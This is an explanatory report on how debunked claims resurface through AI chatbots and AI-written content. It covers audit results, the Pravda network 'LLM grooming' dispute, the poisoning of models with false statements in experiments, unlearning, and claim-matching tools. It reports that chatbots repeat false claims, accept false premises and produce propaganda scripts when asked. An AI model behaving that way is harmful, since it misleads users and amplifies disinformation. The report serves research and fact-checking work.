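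Models rejected 93% of the time the fabrications that at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, compared with 76% for the rest. If every fabrication drew the same number of responses, these percentages imply that fact-checkers had covered only about 18 of the 63. The 93% rate therefore rests on a small number of claims, even though the models were asked about each one 36 times.

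Wack and colleagues think the fact-checks work through training data. When a correction appeared early enough for a model to have learned from it, the model's answers repeated its particular vocabulary. They call this part of the analysis exploratory.

The rival explanation is that fact-checkers choose prominent claims, which also attract news reports and official denials. A model could learn from those that a claim is false, even if its training data didn't include the fact-check. The shared vocabulary is some evidence against this, but models could also have picked up the wording from journalists quoting fact-checkers. To separate the two explanations, researchers could randomly choose which of several equally obscure fabrications to fact-check, then test models trained afterwards.

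Whichever explanation is right, the 93% figure is a better guide to resurgent claims than the overall 81%, because someone has already corrected those claims. It is probably still a little high, since not every correction is a published fact-check.

Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about the same claims before and after publishing its own articles on them, and recorded 39 major errors over five months. Some errors became less common after publication. Two Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT initially said that a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission was real, but only the Gemini models did afterwards. Three models initially accepted as genuine a fabricated image of people forming a human chain around a power plant in Iran, and only Grok did afterwards. The number of models that wrongly said a video of a September 2025 march in Britain showed a march in May 2026 fell from four to one.

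The articles may not explain all of the improvement. Other outlets could have covered the same claims in the meantime, and a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. The remaining errors are more informative because the corrections were by then available to anyone who searched for them. Most of these errors involved pictures or videos, which the chatbot has to match to an article that describes them in words.

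### How often chatbots repeat false claims

The figures that journalists quote most often come from NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites and tracks false claims. In a typical audit, it tests each chatbot on ten false claims, with three prompts for each. The first prompt asks neutrally about the claim, the second assumes it is true and asks for details, and the third imitates somebody trying to produce misinformation, for instance by asking for an article that makes the claim.

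NewsGuard's analysts classify each chatbot response by whether it repeats the false claim, debunks it or does neither (a non-response). In June 2025, 11 chatbots gave 330 responses, of which 94 repeated the claim, 198 debunked it and 38 were non-responses (Talbot and Olson, 2025, *AI False Claims Monitor*). The table compares that audit with three others. The last column excludes non-responses, and the 51% for August 2024 is 100% minus the other two categories.

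| Audit | Repeated the claim | Non-response | Debunked the claim | Repetitions as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) emphasises the rise in false answers from 18% to 35%. But the share of debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%, because chatbots stopped declining to answer. NewsGuard's monthly reports add non-responses to false answers to get a "fail rate", which fell from 49% to 35% over the same year. Whether chatbots got better or worse therefore depends on how harmful a non-answer is. Somebody who gets no answer has not been told that the claim is true, but may go on to find it elsewhere.

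NewsGuard blames web search for the increase. Chatbots used to cite their knowledge cutoff or decline to discuss a sensitive subject, but now they search the web and sometimes treat unreliable sites as credible. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) also attributes the increase to fewer refusals and web access, but adds that both changes made the chatbots more accurate on some prompts.

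The choice of claims must also affect the rate a great deal. The rate went from 28% to 20% to 35% in three consecutive months, faster than most of the chatbots could have changed. Each claim accounts for a tenth of the responses, so a claim that every chatbot repeats on every prompt adds ten percentage points.

Differences between chatbots were larger than the changes over time. Euronews (2025) reported that in August 2025, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers, Gemini in 17%, ChatGPT in 40% and Inflection's Pi in 57%. Each chatbot was given about 30 prompts, so one answer changes its score by about three points, which cannot explain the 47-point gap between Claude and Pi.

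NewsGuard now publishes its audits quarterly. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) put the rate at more than 28%. The announcement of the next audit, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), gives no overall rate. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) has the most recent figures. Lin and Blachez tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China claims and found false information in 24% of responses in English and 33% in Mandarin. These percentages exclude prompts that imitate propagandists, so they would probably be higher under NewsGuard's old method.

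### Chatbots compared with search engines

A chatbot's error rate alone is weak evidence of whether chatbots make people worse informed, because people who don't ask a chatbot would look somewhere else. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the American broadcaster NPR, describes an experiment that compared chatbots with search engines. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each of 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December. One question was neutral, and the other assumed that the narrative was true. Researchers put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines.

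NPR counted a response as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere in the body and reached the right conclusion. Responses that did only some of these were "muddled", and those that did none were complete failures. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. All six pointed out the false premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

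In one muddled answer, Meta AI attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. A network of pro-Russian sites had spread a video imitating Le Point. The answer did not mention until its sixth paragraph that Meta AI could find no official confirmation, and many readers would have stopped before then.

To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically. This rule favors search engines, because one accurate link was enough for a page to pass, even if nobody would have clicked on it. Chatbots still failed less often than search engines did.

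The AI-written summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the search results themselves. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, while Bing's failed to debunk most of the ones they appeared for. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the responses counted as failures offered useful context and links. That is a fair point about how often ordinary users see such errors, but it does not affect the comparison, because the search engines and chatbots got the same questions.

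### Leading questions and fresh claims

A chatbot that answers a neutral question correctly may still accept a falsehood when the question contains one. In the Stanford HAI study, researchers asked six chatbots multiple-choice questions about details of BBC stories published the same day, and the best systems got more than 90% right. When the researchers added a false detail, such as a wrong attribution, to some of the questions, four leading models that had scored between 88% and 96% scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4).

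Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. The questions were unusually hard because they concerned small details of that day's news, so these percentages should not be applied to well-known hoaxes. But people who half remember a false claim are likely to ask questions that assume it is true. For example, somebody who believes the bicycle story would probably ask what happened to the boy who went to war, not whether he existed.

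A claim's age may matter even more. In June 2025, people posted that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese cargo plane secretly flying to Iran. NewsGuard asked the 11 chatbots about the claim six days after the first posts, and six repeated it as fact. The airline had denied the story, but The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au had published it, so a search would have found apparently reliable support. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that the rate was lower in July because the month was quieter and fact-checkers had time to catch up with the claims.

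NewsGuard chooses claims that are currently spreading, many of them new, so its rates probably overstate how often chatbots repeat claims that fact-checkers debunked years ago. But chatbots may still repeat an old claim when it returns, because a search may find dozens of new pages repeating it and only one old article refuting it. In some of the July 2025 responses, chatbots gave hoax sites as much weight as fact-checks, and NewsGuard thinks they were treating frequent repetition as a sign of reliability.

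### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that publish tens of thousands of articles a week. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. It argued that the network's operators were writing more for machines than for people, hoping their articles would end up in training data or search results. Researchers call this "LLM grooming". NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that the chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time, but that figure includes non-responses.

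Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, proposed data voids as another explanation. A data void is a subject on which reliable sources have published little, so a search finds mostly unreliable ones. A chatbot that searches for such a subject may cite a Pravda site simply because few other sites cover it.

The researchers tested four chatbots in April 2025 with 13 prompts. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned broad claims that major outlets had debunked, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories. The researchers entered each prompt four times per chatbot in each of two cities, Manchester and Bern, for a total of 416 responses. Only 21 responses (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a site in the Pravda network, but only four of those used it to support a false claim.

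All 34 citations came from narrowly worded prompts, 14 from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from prompts based on obscure Pravda stories. Prompts about broad, widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda citations would have appeared across all kinds of prompts. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure wording designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some responses that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

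Their results show that Pravda sites rarely mislead people who ask ordinary questions, but are weaker evidence about the network's intentions, because an operator who wanted to influence chatbots would do best to write about subjects that nobody else covers. Lawfare gives an example from January 2025, when Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 pilot called Jepp Hansen had died in a strike on Kryvyi Rih. The pilot did not exist, so no reliable outlet had written about him before the story appeared, and the story filled a data void that its inventor had created.

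The two sides also disagree partly because "grooming" covers both training and retrieval. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, helps to separate them. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive held only 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The chatbots that NewsGuard and Alyukov's team tested in spring 2025 can therefore have learned very little from the network through this archive. The Pravda material in their answers almost certainly came from web searches.

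Models trained since then could be different, although an article's presence in the archive doesn't guarantee that it affects a model. DFRLab tested this with older propaganda and Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model whose training data ends in December 2023. The researchers gave it the opening of a known article to see whether it would continue word for word. It reproduced nearly all of a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT that made a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages, perhaps because Meta had filtered them out. And a model that can reproduce an article from its first sentence won't necessarily endorse it when somebody asks a question.

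If data voids are a large part of the problem, chatbots should do worse on subjects that reliable outlets cover thinly. Lin and Blachez found this pattern for claims about Taiwan, whose local news gets little international attention. Chatbots gave false information in 35% of responses about pro-China claims targeting Taiwan, compared with 20% for those targeting the West. NewsGuard picked only five claims of each kind, so the difference could partly reflect its choices.

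A claim that is well covered in one language can have little reliable coverage in another. When asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot replied that there was no credible evidence of it. In Mandarin, it said yes and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. A chatbot may therefore repeat a debunked claim in translation even though it rejects the original. However, Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher interviewed by NPR, had seen a chatbot find and translate a debunk that existed only in Turkish.

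### Retracted science

Scientific retractions are a hard test of what models retain, because the retraction notice is usually separate from copies and citations of the original paper, which remain online unmarked. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web search the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. Depending on the model, they wrongly classified 82% to 88% of the articles as not retracted. When they identified a retraction, the reason in their answer was often wrong.

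Thelwall concludes that models have little ability to distinguish valid studies from retracted ones. That is true of any particular retracted paper, but the models had retained some information about retractions. When given titles and abstracts, they falsely reported a retraction only 28 times in a comparison set of 34,070 articles that had not been retracted. They were thus far more likely to report a retraction for a retracted article than for one that had not been retracted. The danger is that users will be reassured by an answer of "not retracted", which carries almost no information.

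Developers could try to remove the retracted claim itself through unlearning, which means training a model to stop giving certain answers without damaging the rest of what it knows. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested unlearning on claims from computer science, medicine and retracted papers. The last group contained 141 claims from 91 papers that had been in a public training dataset before they were retracted.

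For each claim, the researchers wrote questions in several formats, such as true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank, and divided the questions into two sets. They then trained the model to forget the answers to one set and checked whether it could still answer the other. If the model had forgotten the claim itself, it should fail on both sets.

Unlearning answers in one form mostly did not remove them in the other. Before unlearning, a small open model called OLMo answered 88% of the first set and 85% of the second correctly. After one method targeted the first set, those scores fell to 45% and 78%. The results were less one-sided when the researchers targeted the second set, where scores fell to 55% on the first and 44% on the second.

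With a Llama model and a different method, scores did fall on both sets of questions, from 85% to 33% on the targeted ones and from 76% to 13% on the others. However, the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge also fell, from 65% to 51%. A developer would be unlikely to accept that much damage to remove 141 claims. Both models were small, and the researchers did not test methods that locate where a claim is stored inside the model, so larger models or other methods may do better.

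### What survives a correction inside a model

Training on the truth is another way to correct a model. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether this training repairs more than the model's answer to a direct question. They trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and then used the models in a guessing game. A simple program takes a list of eight cities and asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four?" It then picks the city that best fits the answers. The program always follows the same rule, so its choices can change only if the model's answers change.

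In one experiment, researchers trained a model on false statements in place of true ones, then trained it on the truth. When asked directly afterward, the model preferred the right capital at least 96% of the time. But in a game where it had to find the right city, it succeeded in only 10.8% of cases, slightly worse than chance. Models that received the same corrective training without seeing the false statements succeeded in 88.4%.

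This partly resembles the continued influence effect in people, who may remember a correction and still reason from the misinformation. But the program chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, and the model's answers were close to random, so it was not still reasoning as if Berlin were in France. When the researchers added false statements alongside true ones, which is closer to what a model finds on the web, the damage was much smaller, and accuracy in the game was 82.7% after the correction.

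Tian and Rizoiu's second experiment is a closer parallel. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people over fires, but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting them. The researchers trained a model on the false posts, on corrected versions or on unrelated text, then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

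Models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after the unrelated text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, while others gave 13, 18 or 133. Searching the answers for "183" would therefore have missed more than half of the false accounts. The models retained the story better than the number, as people often do, which makes them a likely source of new variants of the claim with different wording and numbers.

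### Model retention and human forgetting

A language model's stored numbers stay the same until its developer trains it again, so between updates it keeps both the corrections and the false claims it has learned. In the panel experiments, by contrast, corrections often lost much of their effect on people within two weeks. In the terms of Tambuscio and colleagues' hoax model, a language model's rate of forgetting is zero between updates.

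Further training does not reliably remove a false claim from a model if the new material leaves the subject out. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's studies, models gave the false capital in response to 121 of 165 prompts. After more training on text that never mentioned the countries involved, the number rose to 146. Training on true statements, however, suppressed the false answers. Models seem to need training on the correction, since they do not reliably lose a claim when people stop repeating it.

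People can hear about a correction at any time, but a model's training data doesn't include corrections published after its cutoff. Full Fact recorded a false claim from Grok that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York, the kind of error that comes from relying on data from before he took office. Retrieval can fill this gap if the chatbot searches and finds the right page. In the Stanford HAI study, more than 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot found nothing relevant enough or answered from a page about something slightly different.

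Models are better placed to handle resurgent claims than new ones, because the correction is often years old and well inside the training data. A model that has learned how often a month has five Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays can reject the "money bags" message whichever month the latest copy names. The person asking may have read the same correction in 2010 and forgotten it. If the new version mentions an event after the training cutoff, the model has to recognise the old claim inside it or rely on a search, and by then the results may include articles written by other models.

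## How AI-written text and images bring old claims back

Generative AI could revive a debunked claim in three ways. People can use it to produce new versions of the claim with little effort, or to fabricate evidence that seems to support it. Models can also repeat the claim from articles that other models wrote, without anybody intending to spread it.

### Cheaper variants

People were making variants long before language models existed. They could revive the "money bags" message just by changing the month. Language models make harder changes easy too. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu et al., 2026) describes how models can reword existing claims, translate them and write stories adapted to a particular place within seconds. One request to a chatbot would be enough to move the bicycle story to a Portuguese village, with a local boy and a local war.

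The number of websites that publish AI-written news has grown quickly. NewsGuard had found 49 of them in seven languages in 2023, according to iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites*, and 3,006 in 16 languages by 17 March 2026, according to *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues. NewsGuard counts a site only if AI produces a substantial part of its content without much human oversight, readers could mistake it for an ordinary news site, and it does not clearly disclose its use of AI. These sites tend to publish dozens of articles a day. If each published 24, together they would publish about 72,000 a day.

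The Decoder reported that the number of sites had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 a month. At that pace, the next doubling would take six to ten months. Part of the acceleration may come from better detection, because in March 2026 NewsGuard (2026) announced a system that uses Pangram Labs software to identify AI-written text.

None of these figures measures how many of the articles repeat debunked claims. Sadeghi and colleagues write that the sites often originate false claims, which suggests that many of the claims are new. Many of the sites make money from advertising, and an old hoax might attract as many readers as a new one, but NewsGuard does not report how many of the claims are old. The rapid growth of the Pravda network's output does not show how often it repeats debunked claims either, because some of its articles may contain new false claims or none at all.

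Some AI-made content that looks like a variant of an old claim is a new claim. Full Fact's *Culture & Society* page lists a video that used AI to make it seem that Bill Gates had said a billion people would die from water shortages by 2027. Another video did the same with Elon Musk, a slightly higher death toll and the year 2030. These are separate claims, because proving that Gates never said it does not prove that Musk never did. AI makes it easy to swap the speaker and the date, so it may do more to multiply new claims that follow a familiar pattern than to revive old ones.

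Voice assistants can also turn an existing claim into something that sounds like a radio report. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, tested three of them on 20 claims from NewsGuard's database of false claims. For each claim, they used NewsGuard's usual three prompts, the third of which requested a script presenting the claim as fact. ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live produced false audio for about half of these script requests, one for 45% and the other for 50%, but NewsGuard's article is inconsistent about which was which. Amazon's Alexa+ never repeated a false claim.

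The 45% and 50% apply only when somebody is trying to get false audio. Across all 60 prompts, Gemini repeated the claim 14 times (23%) and ChatGPT 13 times (22%). Excluding the script requests, the two assistants gave eight false answers to 80 prompts, or 10%. Ordinary users were thus much less likely to hear a false claim than people who wanted a spoken version of one, who could get it about half the time.

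The results also depended on the subject. ChatGPT repeated none of the five health claims and Gemini repeated one. When asked for a radio segment saying that the hepatitis B vaccine is unsafe, ChatGPT explained why the claim was wrong. But both assistants produced a segment claiming that Ukrainian oligarchs' children had died in a fire in the Swiss town of Crans-Montana that January. Doubts about vaccines are much older than that rumour and far more people have answered them, which may have helped the assistants reject the health claims. AI companies also take special care over health, and five claims on each subject are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

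NewsGuard attributes Alexa+'s performance to its access to accurate news. Amazon told NewsGuard that it has partnerships with news publishers and has also built safeguards into the product. Results from a single assistant cannot show which of these mattered, and NewsGuard has a commercial interest in crediting access to accurate news because it sells data to AI companies.

### New evidence for an old claim

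A fabricated picture can look like new proof of a debunked claim. John F. Kennedy Jr., the son of President Kennedy, died in a plane crash in July 1999. Since about 2018, some followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory have claimed that he faked his death and secretly supports Donald Trump. In November 2021, a crowd gathered in Dallas expecting him to reappear, and news reports pointed out that he was dead.

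On 13 October 2026 a TikTok user posted a picture of Trump walking beside a man, with the words "The mask is about to come off". Seven weeks later, Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Showing Donald Trump Walking With JFK Jr. Is AI-Generated* (2026) debunked it. Two detection tools rated the picture 99.5% and 99% likely to contain AI-generated content. Such tools can be wrong, but Lead Stories also found the original, a photograph of Trump alone that The New York Times published in June 2025.

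The earlier corrections still refute the claim, because Kennedy died in 1999 and cannot have walked with Trump in 2025. But they do not explain the picture, so somebody who remembers them may think it is new evidence that outweighs them. Lead Stories' article explains the picture but does not go into the evidence that Kennedy died. A doubtful reader might need both the corrections and the article, and the next fabricated picture would need another fact-check.

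In Tambuscio and colleagues' hoax model, convincing evidence would raise a claim's credibility, α. If α rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the verification rate needed to eliminate the claim would rise from two to three times the forgetting rate. Nobody has measured how much a picture like this one raises credibility, so these numbers only illustrate how sensitive the required verification rate is to α.

It is also unclear whether the picture revived the story, because one TikTok post is not evidence of a new rise in circulation. The caption does not name Kennedy, so the post probably meant most to people who already knew the story.

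A claim about weather maps is a better example of AI-made material accompanying an old claim that did come back. During a heatwave in June 2026, people in Europe shared pairs of forecast maps from different years to argue that the media exaggerate hot weather and that global warming is a scam. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026), a monthly report from the European Digital Media Observatory's network of fact-checkers, calls this claim "an evergreen" and says that AI-generated content helped to fuel it. However, disinformation about the climate usually increases in summer, so the heat might have brought the claim back without AI.

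### When models write from other models' articles

AI-written text can bring a false claim back without anyone intending it. Suppose a model is writing about the bicycle in the tree, and its sources include six posts about the boy who went to war and two about Don Puz. It might write that some reports say a boy chained the bicycle there in 1914, while others say a local boy abandoned it in 1954. That sentence describes the sources accurately and does not endorse the false story. But it contains the whole story, so the article becomes another source for it. Another model that uses the article can then repeat the story, perhaps as one side of a dispute.

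Yi Liu tested this process in *When Generated Information Returns*. Liu changed one detail in each of twelve facts to create false versions. For example, NASA held a briefing about Mars in Washington, DC, in September 2015, and the false version placed it in Houston. Other false versions gave the wrong birth year for the musician Carlos Santana and the wrong county for Prescott, Arizona.

Four language models took part, each in a separate simulated community with two writers. In each of five rounds, both writers received twelve texts and wrote a short article for a general audience. Six of the twelve texts gave the false version, two gave the correct one and two provided context. Nobody asked the writers to work out which version was true.

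The experiment varied the other two texts. From the third round onwards, writers in one condition received the two articles their own community had written in the previous round. Writers in the other condition received two more outside texts. Three-quarters of these additional texts gave the false version. The rest of the packet was the same in both conditions, so any difference should come from replacing outside texts with the models' own articles.

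The table shows the fifth round, in which the models wrote 96 articles in each condition. The differences are in percentage points.

| What the article did | With outside texts | With the models' own articles | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained the complete false claim | 85 | 92 | +7.29 | 2.08 to 13.54 |
| Endorsed the false claim | 22 | 14 | −8.33 | −22.92 to 6.25 |
| Explicitly rejected the false claim | 15 | 18 | +3.12 | −3.12 to 10.42 |
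| Adopted the correct version | 25 | 22 | −3.12 | −9.38 to 3.12 |

Only the first difference is clearly distinguishable from chance. The fall in endorsement is larger, but it varied so much between facts that its interval includes zero. DeepSeek, one of the models, endorsed the false version more often when it was given its own articles.

Even the first result depends mostly on one model, Kimi, which wrote six of the seven additional articles that contained the complete false claim. The other three models already included the claim in at least 22 of their 24 articles without any recirculation, so they had little room to get worse. The experiment might have found a larger or more consistent effect if the outside texts had been less heavily weighted towards the false version.

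The overall pattern is clearest in the Houston briefing. When the models read outside texts, six of the eight final articles mentioned Houston without rejecting it, and two endorsed it. When they read their own articles, all eight mentioned Houston without rejecting it, and none endorsed it. According to one article, "most community posts" placed the event in Houston, which was true of its source texts.

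Liu then tested whether editing the models' articles would stop the claim. Wherever an article mentioned the false detail without endorsing or rejecting it, the edit replaced the detail with something vague. For example, "place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location". A model that received the edited article could still get the city's name from the outside texts, and it still wrote that most community posts placed the event in Houston.

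Across the twelve facts, 35 of 48 new articles included the false claim without rejecting it when the detail was left in, and 36 of 48 did when it was removed. In a repeat of the test, the count was 36 in both cases. Fewer than half of the articles given to the models were suitable for editing, and the rest were left unchanged, which would have hidden part of any effect. The edit did make a difference for one invented quotation outside the main set of facts, which one model repeated in both of its articles before the edit and in neither afterwards. The repeat gave the same result.

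Removing a claim from AI-written articles therefore seems to achieve little while plenty of other sources still make it. It could matter more for a claim that people have mostly stopped repeating. If few of the original posts are still easy to find, AI-written articles might be a model's main source for the claim. Liu's experiment cannot test this, because new copies of the false version arrived in every round, so it measured only how a claim persists under constant repetition.

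The set-up was artificial in other ways too. The false details were mostly minor ones that few people would want to spread, and no fact-checker had corrected them. The models also did not find their sources through a search engine. A real search about a well-known hoax might return more corrections than copies of the claim, and a writer with mostly correct sources might leave the false version out.

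Earlier research looked at the search stage. In *Spiral of Silence* (2024), as Liu describes it, researchers repeatedly added AI-generated answers to the documents that a model searched, and these answers could push human-written documents down the rankings. A follow-up, *Breaking the Spiral* (2026), linked the build-up of erroneous documents to questions that the system kept getting wrong. If AI-generated text also pushes human-written pages down the rankings on the web, a chatbot could have more trouble finding an old fact-check that is still online.

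How much recirculation matters depends on how much of the text fed to models was written by other models. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, estimated models' influence on Wikipedia by tracking words that models tend to overuse, such as "crucial" and "additionally". They put it at about 1% in some categories, using versions of the articles up to January 2025. That figure is out of date, and volunteers check Wikipedia far more closely than anybody checks a content farm. It also measures style rather than accuracy, and a sentence that a model has polished can be true. Recirculation is well supported as a mechanism, but nobody has shown how often it revives a debunked claim outside the laboratory.

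### Whether more supply means more circulation

The main objection to this is that false claims were already plentiful. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) accept that AI makes misinformation easier to produce. But they argue that extra supply increases its spread only if people want more misinformation than they can find, and they see no sign of that. Misinformation was already cheap to make and free to read, and most of it went unnoticed. A small group of very active users consumed most of the rest, largely because they distrusted institutions or were strongly partisan.

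Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that attention is limited, so a thousand more false articles do not give anyone more time to read them. Reaching people costs more than writing for them, and AI does not remove that cost. Reliable outlets can also use AI to improve their work. Because people see far more reliable content than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content to tip the balance. They note that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies, and that AI might do more harm elsewhere.

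The 2024 elections were the first large test of AI's predicted effects. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, concluded that these effects had not appeared and that traditional sources of influence had mattered much more. Full Fact drew a similar lesson from that year, and reported in its *Annual Review 2025* that it had predicted AI would be a relatively small part of misinformation.

That prediction now looks out of date. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reported that by October 2026, AI-generated content made up nearly a quarter of everything the organisation checked. ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) found that AI was involved in 1,229 (32%) of 3,876 fact-checked claims from around the world between January and late July 2026.

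European figures are lower and have not risen steadily. EDMO (2025) reported that 12% of the articles its fact-checkers published in October 2025 (210 of 1,722) dealt with AI-made content. The share rose to 14% in November (205 of 1,486), which EDMO called a record. It dropped in May 2026, then rose by four percentage points to 15% in June, when EDMO counted 210 of 1,361 articles.

The number of articles about AI-made content was therefore the same in June 2026 as in October 2025, and the percentage was higher only because the fact-checkers published fewer articles overall. EDMO also thinks a craze for AI-generated videos of World Cup fans probably caused the increase in June. These figures reflect what fact-checkers choose to investigate, and are consistent with AI replacing other ways of making false content without adding to the total.

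Such replacement happens in individual cases. Full Fact found people using both AI-generated footage and an old video of Dubai airport to illustrate attacks on the airport in Riyadh. Either could serve that purpose, and the old video would have been available without AI. In a June 2026 report, Full Fact warned that misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026).

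AI-made content reaches large audiences. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, written with the University of Westminster, examined 112 items that people in Britain had seen tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. It judged that 66 of them (58.9%) had little or no potential to cause specific harms such as unrest, fraud or damage to health. The items were selected examples, so this percentage may not apply to AI-made misinformation in general. The view counts also don't measure how much misinformation the same people would have seen without AI.

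When applied to resurgence, the objection is strongest against easily made variants of an old claim. Anyone who wants to share the bicycle story can already find a copy in seconds, so fifty more versions may change very little. The objection is weaker against fabricated evidence, because a new picture can create demand by giving people a reason to talk about a claim they had lost interest in.

The objection hardly applies to recirculation. Simon, Altay and Mercier deliberately set aside models' accidental errors because they saw no clear route for well-meaning users to spread them. AI-written articles that other models draw on are one such route. Someone who asks a chatbot a neutral question about an obscure old claim may get misinformation without looking for it if AI-written pages repeating the claim outnumber corrections in the search results.

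## How software recognises a claim that has already been checked

A resurgent claim should be the easiest kind for software to check. Somebody has already investigated it and published the answer, so the software only has to find the right article. For a new claim, a model has to find evidence and judge it, or decline to give a verdict. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five models rated claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o was the most accurate, but it declined to classify 43% of the claims.

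Recognising that a claim has already been checked is called claim matching. *That is a Known Lie* (Shaar, Babulkov and colleagues, 2020) defined it as a research task, partly because viral claims often come back and politicians repeat themselves. Donald Trump, for example, had by then made one claim more than 80 times. In this task, software receives a claim and an archive of fact-checked claims, and must rank the entries that help verify the claim, or part of it, above those that don't.

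Shaar and colleagues match a claim with an earlier fact-check if the fact-check helps to verify it, even if the two don't make the same assertion. In one pair from the 2016 presidential debates, the statement "Hillary wants to give amnesty" is matched with a PolitiFact article about whether Hillary Clinton wanted open borders. A journalist could use that article, but its verdict doesn't settle whether she wanted to give amnesty. Shaar and colleagues examined 100 pairs and judged that 48 would be hard to match by simple text comparison.

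### From a post to a fact-check

The software first has to work out what a post claims. The post may contain jokes, hashtags and several claims at once, so some systems use a language model to rewrite it as one plain sentence. Speech is harder to process because, as *The Role of Context in Detecting Previously Fact-Checked Claims* (2021) points out, people in debates and interviews often spread a claim over several sentences.

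The archived claims also need rewriting. Many fact-checkers label their articles with ClaimReview, a standard format that Google and the Duke Reporters' Lab created in 2015 for recording a claim and its rating. *VeriTaS* (2026) found that the claim text in these records is often malformed, reveals the verdict or omits the picture the claim is about, and used models to rewrite about 72,000 claims.

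Rewriting a claim can introduce errors. *DiNaM* (Sosnowski, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2025) found that models often keep the debunking when they extract a false claim from a fact-check. For example, "Images show Pope Francis in a puffy, bright white coat" sometimes became "AI-generated images show Pope Francis" in the coat, so the archive contains a true statement instead of the false claim.

Next, an embedding model converts the post and every archived claim into vectors, which are lists of numbers, often several hundred long. Developers train the model so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

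similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. For the short vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0. The software can calculate the archive's vectors in advance, so it can quickly compare a new post with hundreds of thousands of fact-checks and sort them by similarity.

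A language model can then read the post alongside each of the top candidates and decide whether they match. Doing this for the whole archive would be too slow. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on this step, using 16,000 pairs of posts and fact-checked claims that an embedding model had retrieved. Human annotators judged only 16% of the pairs relevant, so a model at this stage mostly has to reject wrong candidates.

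Cohere's Command R+ had the highest average F1 score when the post and the fact-check were in the same language (83%), and Mistral Large had the highest when they were in different languages (81%). This average gives relevant and irrelevant pairs equal weight, so a model cannot score well by labelling every pair irrelevant. The human annotators agreed only moderately (0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so some of the models' errors are probably disputable. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

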